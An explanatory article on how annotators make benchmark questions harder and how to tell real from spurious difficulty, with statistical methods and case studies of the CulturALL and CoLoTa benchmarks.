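# How human annotators make benchmark questions harder, and how to tell whether the added difficulty is real

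## What it means to make a benchmark question harder

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. Each question comes with a reference answer, and together they form an *item*. A program, a person or another model checks each response against the reference answer, and a model's score is usually the share of items it gets right.

When models get most of a benchmark's items right, its makers often rework the existing items. A *seed item* is an item before anyone has edited it, whether a person or a model wrote it. A *difficulty-raising edit* is a change meant to make the seed item harder while leaving one correct answer. Keeping one correct answer is usually the hard part. An edit can lower scores because the question now takes more knowledge or thought, or because it has become confusing, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which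 happened.

### Why makers edit old items

A benchmark loses much of its use once the best models all score about the same on it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call this saturation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*: the top models' scores are too close to tell the models apart reliably, and they are near the highest level observed. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth model with the gap that chance alone could produce. It showed high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, and larger ones less so. Keeping the test questions secret made no visible difference, but the evidence is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks did so. Saturation can also be good news, since sometimes the models have mastered the task.

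Scores on a hard benchmark can rise quickly. Tier 4 of FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the best model scored 38% on it earlier in 2026. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported that the new model scored 98%, on a version that Epoch had revised in the meantime.

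Writing a new set of questions is expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, cite a benchmark of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million, and note that FrontierMath took more than 60 mathematicians to produce around 300 problems. Editing an existing question reuses its topic, its format and much of the checking. It also preserves coverage, since deleting the easy questions would lose whatever subjects they covered. Benchmarks can also have gaps in difficulty. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, found that 8 of 25 benchmarks had no questions in a stretch covering at least a tenth of their difficulty range. They filled such gaps by having a language model rewrite questions of neighbouring difficulty and experts review the results, partly because the neighbouring questions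 show roughly how hard the new one should be.

An edited item, unlike a new one, can also be compared with its earlier version, but it inherits the seed's mistakes. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced a good part of the wrong answers in current benchmarks to errors that later makers had copied unchanged from older datasets.

### One question, five edits

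Suppose the question in an invented seed item is "What is the time difference between London and Tokyo in summer?" The answer is eight hours, because London is then one hour ahead of Greenwich time and Tokyo is nine hours ahead all year.

| Edit | Wording | Answer | What the answerer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed item) | It is noon in London on 1 July, and British clocks are on summer time. What time is it in Tokyo? | 8 p.m. | Two common facts, one subtraction |
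| Long-tail swap | The same, with "the Chatham Islands" for "Tokyo" | 11.45 p.m. | Recall of an obscure fact |
| Added circumstances | It is noon in London on Wednesday 1 July, and British clocks are on summer time. Ken, in Tokyo, takes calls from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, but on Thursdays he starts at 11. At what London time can a colleague next reach him? | 3 a.m. on Thursday | Careful reading, several steps of reasoning |
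| Removed hint | It is noon in London on 1 July. What time is it in Tokyo? | 8 p.m. | Unprompted recall of summer time |
| Composition | The seed, with "the capital of the country that hosted the 1998 Winter Olympics" for "Tokyo" | 8 p.m. | Recall of another fact, and joining it to the rest |
| Changed condition | It is noon in London on 1 July, in a year when Britain has abolished summer time. What time is it in Tokyo? | 9 p.m. | Close reading, against habit |

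For *CulturALL*, a benchmark of everyday questions from 51 regions, Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave annotators a list of named techniques: the swap, the addition or removal of context, and the composition. Changing a condition is better suited to mathematics, where a small alteration can make the textbook method fail.

A *long-tail entity* is a person, place or thing about which little has been written, so models saw little of it in training. One example is the Chatham Islands, a New Zealand archipelago of several hundred people. Researchers need a proxy for how much has been written about an entity. *TailNLG* (2026) counts the facts recorded about it in Wikidata, an open database, but acknowledges that this count misses cultural factors in who gets written about. A *long-tail swap* replaces a well-known entity with a long-tail one. Ideally, this makes only the recall harder, but edits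 rarely change just one thing. The Chatham Islands' time zone is 45 minutes off the whole hour, so swapping them into a question about local time also adds arithmetic.

Removing the hint also involves memory. Most people and all recent models know about summer time, so the edit tests whether they think of it unprompted. The Olympic version is a *compositional question*, which the answerer can solve only by combining two or more facts or skills, and an error in any of them makes the answer wrong. The version with the changed condition requires the same knowledge as the seed, but anyone who has learned "July, so add eight hours" will get it wrong unless they notice that the premise has changed.

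### Hard for whom?

The simplest measure of an item's difficulty is the share of a stated group that fails it. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) explains that educational testers have long used the complementary measure, "item facility", which is the share who answer correctly. For benchmarks, the group is usually a panel of models. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) took the average error rate of such a panel as the true difficulty and asked a language model to rate the difficulty of questions it had written. On language-understanding questions, its ratings were a poor guide to the real error rates, with a correlation of only 0.089. Having the model answer each question several times and counting how often it missed the reference answer raised the correlation to 0.415.

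Difficulty has to be measured against a stated group because the number changes with the group. Adding a few weak models to the panel makes every item harder, even if its text stays the same. The difference between models and people can be enormous. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) collected 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but the average fell to 85.8% when consistent success was required across a family of four closely related prompts. FrontierMath shows the reverse, since nearly everyone alive would fail a Tier 4 problem that GPT-6 Astra solves.

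A claim about how hard items are for people needs a *human baseline*, the score of suitable people who answer the items without seeing the reference answers. Benchmark makers more often use a *model screen*, a rule that keeps, rejects or sends back items according to whether chosen models answer them correctly. Items kept by the screen are hard for those models at the time of screening. The makers still have to find out how other models, or people, do on them.

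Item response theory, a framework from educational testing, tries to separate the difficulty of the item from the ability of whoever happened to take it. In the two-parameter version, which Land and Bikel trace to Birnbaum (1968), the probability that a model of ability θ answers an item correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here *b* is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of success is one half, and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance changes around that point. A model one unit above the item's difficulty has a 73% chance of success if *a* is 1 and a 95% chance if *a* is 3. An edit that makes an item properly harder should raise *b* and leave *a* reasonably high. Low discrimination is a warning sign because its usual causes include guessing, ambiguous wording and irrelevant complexity, according to *FoundationalASSIST*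 (2026), a study of school mathematics problems. Estimating *a* and *b* takes a lot of data, though, and benchmarks have many items and few test-takers. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), the 25 most discriminating items of one benchmark kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in a second fit, until the researchers added statistical constraints.

### Counting items gained and lost

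In a *paired comparison* the same models answer each seed item and its edited version. Suppose one model takes 60 such pairs, with these invented results:

| | Edited version right | Edited version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed item right | 33 | 12 (lost) | 45 |
| Seed item wrong | 3 (gained) | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 36 | 24 | 60 |

The score falls from 75% to 60%. The 15-point drop is the lost items minus the gained ones, divided by the number of pairs: (12 − 3)/60. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the drop, ignoring the 45 pairs where nothing changed. If the edits made no difference, each of the 15 changed items would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 3, in either direction, would occur about 3.5% of the time. If the same drop came from 24 losses and 15 gains, the figure would be about 20%, and the drop would be weak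 evidence that the edits had any effect. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) works through the same arithmetic for two methods tried on 20 problems.

The standard error of a score says how far it would typically wander if the maker had drawn a different set of similar questions. For right-or-wrong items Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

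$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the score and *n* the number of items. At a score of 50%, 60 items give a standard error of 6.5 points and 300 items give 2.9. The usual 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, so about 13 points either side for the small set and 6 for the larger one. Many sets of edited items are closer to 60 than to 300 once their makers split them by kind of edit.

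Pairing each seed question with its edited version recovers some of the lost precision, because the two tend to be easy or hard together. In the invented results, the 95% interval for the drop would run from −1.5 to 31.5 points if calculated from the two totals alone, which includes zero. Using the item-by-item differences narrows it to roughly 3 to 27. With 300 pairs in the same proportions, it would be about 10 to 20.

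Bowyer and colleagues show that the standard interval from these formulas is too narrow below a few hundred items and breaks down for scores near 0% or 100%. For a model that answers 60 out of 60 items correctly, it gives an error of zero, whereas the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 94% to 100%. Several edited versions of one seed item also do not count as independent items. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error. Even a large benchmark may be unable to detect a very small difference. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculated that a benchmark of 12,032 items was too small to separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs in its top ten with conventional reliability.

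Models also give different answers to the same question on different tries. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons this usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does. Some items would therefore switch between right and wrong if the maker asked the unedited seed twice. Averaging several answers per item reduces this noise a good deal. Wang estimates that on a 164-item coding test, pairing and averaging together lower the smallest detectable difference between two models from 11 points to between 2 and 4. If the maker picks seeds because a model got them right, some of those right answers were luck, and the score will drop on a second run even if the edit adds no difficulty. The seed score therefore has to come from a fresh run.

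Even a solid drop may show only that the model is sensitive to changes in the question. Kelly and colleagues found that the gap between the prompt families a model could solve at least once and those it solved consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points across 18 models. To check for this sensitivity, the maker can also test a *control edit*, a change of similar size that is not meant to add difficulty. In the time-zone item, for example, the maker could change noon to one o'clock, which makes the answer 9 p.m. If edits like that cause models to miss as many items they previously got right as the long-tail swap does, the swap has not shown that obscure places make the questions harder.

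### When the difficulty is in the item

A *valid item* is clear and answerable, and its reference answer is correct. *Spurious difficulty* means low scores that come from an item that is ambiguous, underspecified or broken, or that has the wrong reference answer. Suppose the maker of the long-tail swap writes "Waitangi", the main settlement of the Chatham Islands, and keeps 11.45 p.m. as the reference answer. A much better-known Waitangi is in the north of New Zealand's North Island, where it is 11 p.m. A model that answers 11 p.m. is correct on the question as written, but its answer is marked wrong. Every model might fail the item for this reason, and it would then be classed as hard.

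Removing hints can go wrong in a similar way. Removing the summer-time clause makes the question harder, but removing the date as well leaves two possible answers, 8 p.m. and 9 p.m.

Response patterns can help to find such items. Stronger models do better on questions that are really difficult, but they often do worse when the reference answer is wrong, because they are more likely to give the true answer. Land and Bikel searched for that inverted pattern in the responses of 114 models to seven benchmarks. A language model weighing other models' judgements classed 95% of the 200 most suspicious items as mislabelled, so the figure measures agreement with that process. They also point out that the best models may keep missing the reference answer because the item is too hard for them, so the pattern is only a reason to read the item. A human baseline can expose a faulty item too, but it needs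 suitable people. Those who know New Zealand would split between the two Waitangis and quickly reveal the fault, while others would get the question wrong for unrelated reasons.

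## Rewriting easy questions about everyday life in 51 regions: CulturALL

Lin and colleagues released CulturALL in April 2026 to test models on questions that people might ask in daily life, in their own language. It has 2,610 items in 14 languages about 51 countries and regions. The team thought older cultural benchmarks relied too much on encyclopedic trivia, and wanted items that require applying knowledge to a situation. One example, in Chinese, involves choosing flowers in late August. Answering it requires working out which festival falls then, what its customs are and what different flowers symbolize.

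Partway through production, human annotators could rewrite easy items to make them harder. The finished benchmark is hard for 2025 models, the best of which scored 44.48%. It is unclear how much of that difficulty came from the rewriting, because several other steps also affected which items were kept and how hard they were.

### Drafting and screening

Every item has a scenario, a question, a short objective answer and an explanation. If a short answer wouldn't work, the question writer uses a four-option multiple-choice question instead. Question writers use the main language of the place and leave out explicit hints. The scenario often doesn't name the country, so a model has to infer it from vocabulary, idioms or institutions.

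People wrote some of the drafts, and GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, wrote the others. People drew on their own experience or adapted a question from another language. For instance, a Chinese question about a visa for Hong Kong might prompt a French annotator to write about a Belgian work permit. GPT-4o turned questions from six public benchmarks into scenarios, with instructions to keep the answers and the knowledge being tested. It also drafted items from 3,518 web pages, mostly posts on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. The makers searched for these pages in Chinese, and GPT-4o translated them into the main language of the relevant region. An item in Kazakh about life in Kazakhstan may therefore be based on a Chinese speaker's post about the country.

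Some of these seed items were probably hard from the start. One of the six benchmarks is MultiNRC, a set of more than 1,000 reasoning questions written by native speakers of French, Spanish and Chinese and assembled by Scale AI, a data-labelling company. If a model fails an item derived from MultiNRC, the difficulty may come from the original question rather than from the changes made by CulturALL's annotators.

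GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen-Max, all models from 2024, then answered each draft. Drafts that two or three of them got right counted as easy and went to an annotator. The rest counted as challenging and skipped the editing stage.

A draft with a wrong reference answer can pass this screen as challenging, as the question about Waitangi would. An easy draft has a reference answer that at least two models agreed with, so the seeds that people edited probably had correct reference answers more often than the drafts that skipped editing.

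### Fifteen volunteers

Fifteen volunteers from universities and company research labs did the annotation. Eleven were native speakers of the language they worked in. The other four were Chinese nationals who had studied Korean, Spanish, English or Japanese for eight to twenty years. Lin and colleagues describe these four as near-native, with more than five consecutive years of residence and study in the language community, but their table gives one year of residence for the annotator for Japanese and lists none for the annotators for Korean and Spanish.

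Chinese had two annotators. Every other language had only one, who could be covering many countries. CulturALL's list of regions pairs Spanish with seven countries, including Spain and Peru, and English with twelve, including Fiji, Nigeria and Ireland. Few people know the everyday rules of that many places.

Before starting, each volunteer had to label a trial batch of ten examples accurately. Volunteers were then instructed to read the item requirements and the list of techniques for raising difficulty, fetch an easy item for their language and region, and make it harder if possible. They could use more than one technique on an item, or leave it unchanged if they saw no way to improve it. Lin and colleagues set no target for how much harder an item should become, and they don't describe rerunning the three screening models after an edit. The format of a finished item also has no field for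 whether or how anyone edited it.

### One trip to Hong Kong, edited three ways

The paper illustrates each technique with a fragment about travel, and the fragments make sense together if the seed question is about what a particular traveller needs to enter Hong Kong.

The long-tail swap replaces "Hong Kong" with "MacLehose Trail", a hiking route in the territory. Answering the question now requires knowing where the trail is, but the entry rules and the answer stay the same. This differs from replacing Tokyo with the Chatham Islands in a time-zone question, which requires a new and more obscure fact. The MacLehose swap is closer to a composition, since it adds a step that leads back to the same well-known place. It can also change the question by accident, because a trail may have its own rules, about camping for example. The annotator has to make sure that the question is still about crossing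 the border.

The second technique changes the context. An annotator can add details that make the answer depend on a condition, such as whether the traveller already has a visa from an earlier trip, or cut a detail that gives the answer away. Both are easy to get wrong. An earlier visa may not determine the answer unless the scenario also gives its type and expiry date, and an annotator who cuts the traveller's nationality as a "hint" leaves a question with many correct answers.

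The annotator makes a compositional question by combining the entry requirements for Hong Kong and Bangkok. A model with an 80% chance of knowing each set of rules would get both right 64% of the time, if the two chances are independent. The score falls even though neither set of rules is more obscure. Entry rules also change, so a question that depends on two sets will probably go out of date sooner.

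### Peer review

The volunteers then reviewed items that other people or GPT-4o had produced. They accepted 75.0%, revised 8.1% and rejected 16.9%. If these shares cover every item, they reviewed at least 3,140 items, or about 210 per volunteer.

Reviewers checked the region and topic labels, whether the item met the requirements, the English translation, and whether the content was sensitive or offensive. The checklist doesn't separately ask reviewers to check whether the reference answer is true, though they could presumably reject a false one for failing the requirements. It is also unclear which reviewers could have recognized a false answer. When the only Khmer annotator had written or edited an item, someone else had to review it, and would have relied on GPT-4o's English translation unless they read Khmer.

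In a last check, all 100 items drawn at random from the final dataset met the criteria. But the 95% Wilson interval for the share of faulty items still extends to almost 4%, and the reviewers could catch only the faults they were able to recognise.

Lin and colleagues do not report separate rejection rates for edited and unedited items, so the overall rate can't show whether editing damaged items. A clearly higher rate among the edited items would have been a warning sign.

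### Scores of 2025 models

The makers tested eight models in 15 settings, which varied the amount of reasoning and the use of web search. They chose the models from the public Text Arena leaderboard of 18 August 2025. GPT-4o compared each response with the reference answer and marked it right or wrong. Nobody appears to have published CulturALL scores for models released in 2026, so current models may score considerably higher than the ones tested.

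| Setting | Web search | All items | "Easy" subset | "Hard" subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 44.48% | 92.55% | 18.47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 37.89% | 90.85% | 10.07% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | No | 37.59% | 91.28% | 10.28% |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | No | 36.70% | 91.49% | 9.44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 33.68% | 78.30% | 12.78% |
| Qwen3-235B | No | 23.68% | 67.23% | 4.65% |

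Web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 6.59 points. With 2,610 items, the standard error of each score is just under one point, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The Qwen models gained almost nothing from search, and Lin and colleagues suspect that these models had not learned to use the results well. Extra reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 5.21 points but made no visible difference to GPT-5, which scored between 37.2% and 37.6% at all three settings.

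Scores also varied by language. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 69.80% on the Bengali items, about twice its overall score. Japanese was among the harder languages and Serbian among the easier. Most languages had a single annotator, so the scores don't show whether a difference comes from the language or the annotator. The Japanese items may really be harder, or they may contain more mistakes, since their annotator had only a year of residence.

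Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search scored 36.40% on an English translation of the whole benchmark, 8.08 points lower than it scored in the original languages. In 2022, by contrast, Yin and colleagues reported that models tended to do better in English. Lin and colleagues suggest that the score fell because translation dilutes the cultural context.

A simpler explanation for part of the drop may be that translating a question into English hides where it takes place. If the scenario doesn't name a country, the language is often the best clue. A question in Kazakh about the speed limit on a motorway is probably about Kazakhstan. In English it could be about anywhere, and a model that gives the American limit has interpreted the question reasonably. The translated question would then be underspecified, and its added difficulty spurious. Whatever the cause, translation lowered the best setting's score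 by 8 points, though nobody intended it to make the questions harder.

### What "Hard" means in CulturALL

After testing, the makers removed every item that all 15 settings had solved. They then labeled the remaining 2,610 items by how many settings had solved them. These labels are separate from the earlier screen, which used three older models.

| Subset | Settings that solved the item | Items | Average score the rule allows | Actual average |
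|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 to 14 | 470 | 66.7% to 93.3% | 78.5% |
| Medium | 5 to 9 | 700 | 33.3% to 60.0% | 46.6% |
| Hard | 0 to 4 | 1,440 | 0% to 26.7% | 9.2% |

On the Hard subset, the average score across the 15 settings cannot exceed 4/15, or 26.7%. This limit would hold even if the annotators had never edited a question, so the low average is not evidence that their edits worked.

The limit applies only to the average, so a single setting could have done much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of only 18.47% therefore shows that these items are hard for it or that many of them are faulty. On average, fewer than 1.5 of the 15 settings solved a Hard item.

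Which items count as Hard also depends on how often each model appears in the panel. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each appear three times, Claude Opus 4 twice, and Claude Sonnet 4 once. An item that only GPT-5 and Sonnet can solve has at most four correct settings, so it is Hard. An item that only GPT-5 and Opus can solve can reach five, which would make it Medium.

Web search shows the same effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash with search ranks tenth on the Easy subset but third on the Hard one, where it beats GPT-5 at its highest reasoning level. This is a large exception to Lin and colleagues' claim that the ranking of the settings stays consistent across the three subsets. The three Gemini settings with search take the top three places on the Hard subset, which suggests that some Hard items depend on facts a model can look up, as items might after a successful long-tail swap. But this result is partly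 a product of the sorting, because an item that only those three settings can solve has three correct answers out of 15 and is therefore always Hard.

Removing the items that all 15 settings solved lowered every score. Lin and colleagues do not say how many they removed, but if it was 300, putting them back would raise the best score from 44.48% to about 50%. The removal also affects any judgement about the edits, because it discards the clearest failures, which are the easy items that an annotator rewrote and all 15 settings still solved.

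### The comparison that would measure the edits

The paper doesn't report how many items the annotators edited, what models scored on them before and after, or how well people do on them. Measuring the effect of the edits would require comparing each easy draft with the version made from it, with models answering both several times in a fresh run. The makers would also need to record which technique each annotator used and how many items stayed the same. Assigning techniques at random would allow a fairer comparison between them, because annotators who choose for themselves will pick whichever technique suits the seed.

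A control edit for the MacLehose Trail could use Victoria Harbour instead. The harbour is also in Hong Kong, so replacing the territory's name with it adds the same link to the chain, but it is famous. People from the region who had not worked on the benchmark could answer both versions to provide a human baseline. The control edit and the baseline would both have to come before anyone removed the items that every model solves.

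*CultureForest* (2026), a benchmark of social norms in 53 countries and regions, includes a similar comparison, though it varies the format of a question rather than having people edit it to make it harder. Each of its 5,378 questions comes in three formats. In the first, the model picks the one acceptable behaviour from four options. In the second, it judges each option separately and has to get all four right. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, fell from 96.31% in the first format to 50.64% in the second, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 91.58% to 52.22%. The norms and options are the same, so the change of format must account for the drop. Much of the drop may be arithmetic, since a model that judges each option correctly 85% of the time would get all four right only 52% of the time if its errors were independent. In the third format, the model sees no options and writes its own response.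 The two models scored 57.14 and 56.37, but these scores are on a scale from −100 to 100 and can't be compared with the percentages.

The full comparison may no longer be possible for CulturALL. Lin and colleagues promise to release the finished dataset with documentation, the main code and all the model outputs. They don't list the drafts from before editing, or a record of which items changed. If they release only what they list, nobody outside the team can compare the questions before and after the original edits. Outsiders could trace some items back to the six public benchmarks, but GPT-4o had already rewritten those questions as scenarios before the annotators saw them, so any difference in scores would combine the effects of GPT-4o's changes and the annotators' edits.

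Researchers could run some other tests with the finished items, such as measuring a human baseline. They could also use the model outputs to look for the inverted pattern that Land and Bikel searched for, although eight models are few compared with Land and Bikel's 114. And they could reverse the rewrites, by replacing obscure names with famous ones or splitting joined questions in two, and count how many more items the same models solve. The result would probably overstate how much difficulty the volunteers added, because the items that every setting solved have already been removed.

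## Replacing well-known names with obscure ones: CoLoTa

CulturALL's annotators could swap a famous name for an obscure one, but the paper doesn't report scores from before and after the swap. For *CoLoTa*, Toroghi, Guo and Sanner (2025) rewrote queries from two older benchmarks around obscure entities and tested the same models on the originals and the rewrites. Every language model was less accurate on the rewrites, by 15 to 42 points. It's unclear how much of that loss the names caused, because the rewriters changed other things too.

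### Why rarity lowers scores

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted how many documents in a model's training text mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question asking which city Dante was born in, these documents mention both Dante and Florence. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the largest BLOOM model correctly answered 25% of the questions that had about ten such documents and over 55% of those that had ten thousand.

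Two further tests by Kandpal and colleagues suggested that models did worse on rare facts because they had had few chances to learn them, not because the questions were harder to understand. In the first, they trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on the questions that had lost many documents. In the other test, people who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, and models given the right paragraph showed the same pattern.

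Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, reached a similar result with an easier-to-obtain measure of popularity, the monthly views of an entity's Wikipedia page. GPT-3 got 35% of their 14,000 questions right, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular entities. Larger models improved mainly on questions about popular entities. Questions about which country something is in were an exception, since models could often guess the answer from the name. Mallen and colleagues left open whether popularity would matter in the same way for commonsense knowledge.

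Recent models have stored far more facts. To test whether a model had stored a fact, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, showed it the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact and checked whether it could supply the fact. They also asked ordinary questions about the same fact. Gemini 3 Pro, a late-2025 model, had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it could reliably answer questions about 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Letting it reason narrowed that gap from about 21 points to 12.5. An obscure name may therefore make it harder for a model to retrieve a fact it has learned. All these facts came from Wikipedia, though, and models may never have learned facts more obscure than these.

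The effect also depends on the model, because a model that recalls little about famous entities has little accuracy to lose from a swap. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted entities into three bands by their number of Wikidata statements and found that Llama 4 Scout's recall was about 9% in all three.

### From Tokyo to Victor Povzner's hometown

CoLoTa's seed items come from StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several unstated steps, and CREAK, a set of claims to mark true or false. Half of the 3,300 rewritten queries are questions and half are claims. Two annotators first checked that Wikidata contained the facts needed to answer each one. To replace a famous entity, the rewriters searched Wikidata for entities with similar properties and picked one at random from those with far fewer recorded facts.

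One seed question is "Could someone in Tokyo take a taxi to the Metropolitan Museum of Art?" The rewritten version is "Could someone in Victor Povzner's hometown take a taxi to the Jamjuree Art Gallery?" Povzner is a diver from Vaughan, Canada, and the gallery is in Thailand. Both questions require the same common sense, that a taxi can't cross an ocean, so the answer is still no.

The rewriters replaced both places and also added a step, since answering now requires working out where Povzner comes from. That makes the taxi question compositional as well as a long-tail swap, like CulturALL's question about the hiking trail in Hong Kong. Toroghi and colleagues made some queries harder in this way on purpose, but they don't report how many.

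A model that recognizes none of these names can still guess well by answering "no", because two places chosen at random are rarely close enough to travel between by taxi.

Counting Wikidata facts doesn't always identify obscure entities. One of CoLoTa's example queries asks whether Kim Dae-jung could form a polo team from his children, but Kim was president of South Korea and won the Nobel Peace Prize.

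### Correcting for guesses and refusals

OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 83% to 64% on the questions and from 92% to 72% on the claims. These raw scores are hard to interpret because every query has only two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. Declining to answer would score zero, although it is arguably better than guessing.

A simple correction deals with both. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the queries, flips a coin on a share *g* and declines the rest. Its accuracy *A* and its answer rate *R*, the share of queries it answers at all, are then

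$$A = k + \tfrac{g}{2}, \qquad R = k + g,$$

so

$$k = 2A - R.$$

This is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. The table applies it to the scores that Toroghi and colleagues report for models asked to reason step by step without worked examples. Each cell lists the seed score, then the CoLoTa score.

| Model and task | Accuracy | Answer rate | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
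| GPT-4o, questions | 83% → 64% | 100% → 97% | 66% → 31% |
| OpenAI o1, questions | 88% → 67% | 100% → 97% | 76% → 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, questions | 73% → 52% | 100% → 99% | 46% → 5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, questions | 65% → 50% | 86% → 70% | 44% → 30% |
| GPT-4o, claims | 92% → 72% | 100% → 97% | 84% → 47% |
| OpenAI o1, claims | 93% → 71% | 99% → 99% | 87% → 43% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, claims | 92% → 66% | 100% → 100% | 84% → 32% |
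| Llama-3.3-70B, claims | 84% → 42% | 97% → 71% | 71% → 13% |

All four are 2024 models. The correction makes most of the drops much larger. GPT-4o's 64% on the rewritten questions is what a model would score if it knew about a third of the answers and guessed nearly all the rest. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored barely above chance on these questions.

Llama-3.3-70B had the largest drop in accuracy, from 84% to 42% on the claims, but much of it came from refusals. The model refused 3% of the original claims and 29% of the rewritten ones, while its wrong answers rose from 13% to 29%. On the questions, refusals explain the whole drop, and the share of wrong answers fell slightly, from 21% to 20%. GPT-4o and o1 nearly always answered. On the questions, GPT-4o's wrong answers rose from 17% to 33% and o1's from 12% to 30%.

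Refusals can distort a comparison even more than this. *CR-LT-KGQA* (Guo, Toroghi and Sanner, 2024) used the same method to build a 350-query forerunner of CoLoTa. After the rewriting, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the questions fell from 70% to 32%, but the share it answered also fell, from 89% to 41%. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer barely changed, from 79% to 78%. Reporting right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately would avoid the problem.

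The correction assumes that guesses are right half the time. A model with a false belief is right less often, and one that picks up a hint from a name is right more often. The balance of answers also matters, but Toroghi and colleagues don't report it. If "no" or "false" were correct for 65% of the rewritten queries, a model that always gave that answer would beat GPT-4o's score on the questions.

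It is also unclear how many queries each score covers. *ARK-V1* (Klein and Ohnemus, 2025) describes CoLoTa as a set of 200 questions, the number in the forerunner. Even with only 200 pairs, chance would be very unlikely to produce GPT-4o's 19-point drop, but it could easily produce a difference of three or four points between two models.

### Missing facts or faulty reasoning?

Toroghi and colleagues also checked responses from o1 and GPT-3.5 by hand. They scored factuality as the share of a response's statements that Wikidata supports, and reasoning as the share of responses in which every step follows from the ones before. GPT-3.5, for example, got no credit for arguing that a film's director was unlikely to fast during Ramadan because the film's subject was an Orthodox Christian.

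| Model and task | Factuality | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1, questions | 95% → 69% | 100% → 83% |
| OpenAI o1, claims | 99% → 63% | 100% → 88% |
| GPT-3.5, questions | 63% → 54% | 90% → 89% |
| GPT-3.5, claims | 76% → 59% | 93% → 91% |

Factuality fell more than reasoning in every row, which suggests that missing knowledge is the main problem. Toroghi and colleagues conclude, largely from o1's results, that the rewritten queries also cause more reasoning errors.

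The drop in factuality scores probably exaggerates how much more often models make false statements about the substitutes. The rewriters chose these substitutes because Wikidata has few facts about them, so a true statement about one of them is more likely to lack support there. For a later dataset, the group also checked Wikipedia before counting a statement as unsupported.

The reasoning scores are also open to question. Guo and colleagues had expected them to stay about the same, since a new name leaves the reasoning steps largely unchanged, and GPT-3.5's scores barely changed. But all sixteen of GPT-3.5's factuality and reasoning scores in the CoLoTa paper, counting a second set of prompts, are identical to those in the forerunner. They were probably copied from it, in which case the two models may not have been given the same queries. O1's larger drop might come from the added steps,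 or from missing facts, if a model that can't identify Povzner jumps to a conclusion and the person checking marks this as faulty reasoning.

A better test is to supply the facts and see whether the errors go away. Klein and Ohnemus let models look up facts in Wikidata one step at a time while answering the 200 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 76.5% of them and got 96% of those right, while GPT-5 Mini answered 77% and got 95% of those right. After the correction for guessing, their scores on all 200 questions are about 71% and 69%, compared with 37% for o1 working from memory. Klein and Ohnemus didn't run the same models without the database, so this comparison is between different models, and the questions the models answered may have been the easier ones. Still, the models rarely reasoned badly once they had found the facts.

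Flawed items caused some of the remaining errors. One question asks whether Maria de Ventadorn, who lived in the 12th century, could have spoken to someone 100 miles away. The reference answer is no, because she had no telephone. Two models answered yes, with the explanation that she could have sent a messenger. The question would be just as ambiguous with a better-known medieval name, so its difficulty doesn't come from the name's obscurity.

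### How much of the drop comes from the names?

The added steps should make CoLoTa's queries harder than a swap alone would, but other changes probably made some of them easier. The rewriters repaired unclear wording and removed false assumptions. The claim "All nuns act in holy ways" became "Léocadie Gascoin considered her job to be holy," which is clearer but changes what is being claimed. A seed question about whether François Mitterrand and Barack Obama "ever" met while both were president became a question about whether two lesser-known politicians could have met. If the original wording misled models, repairing it would raise scores and hide part of the effect of using obscure names.

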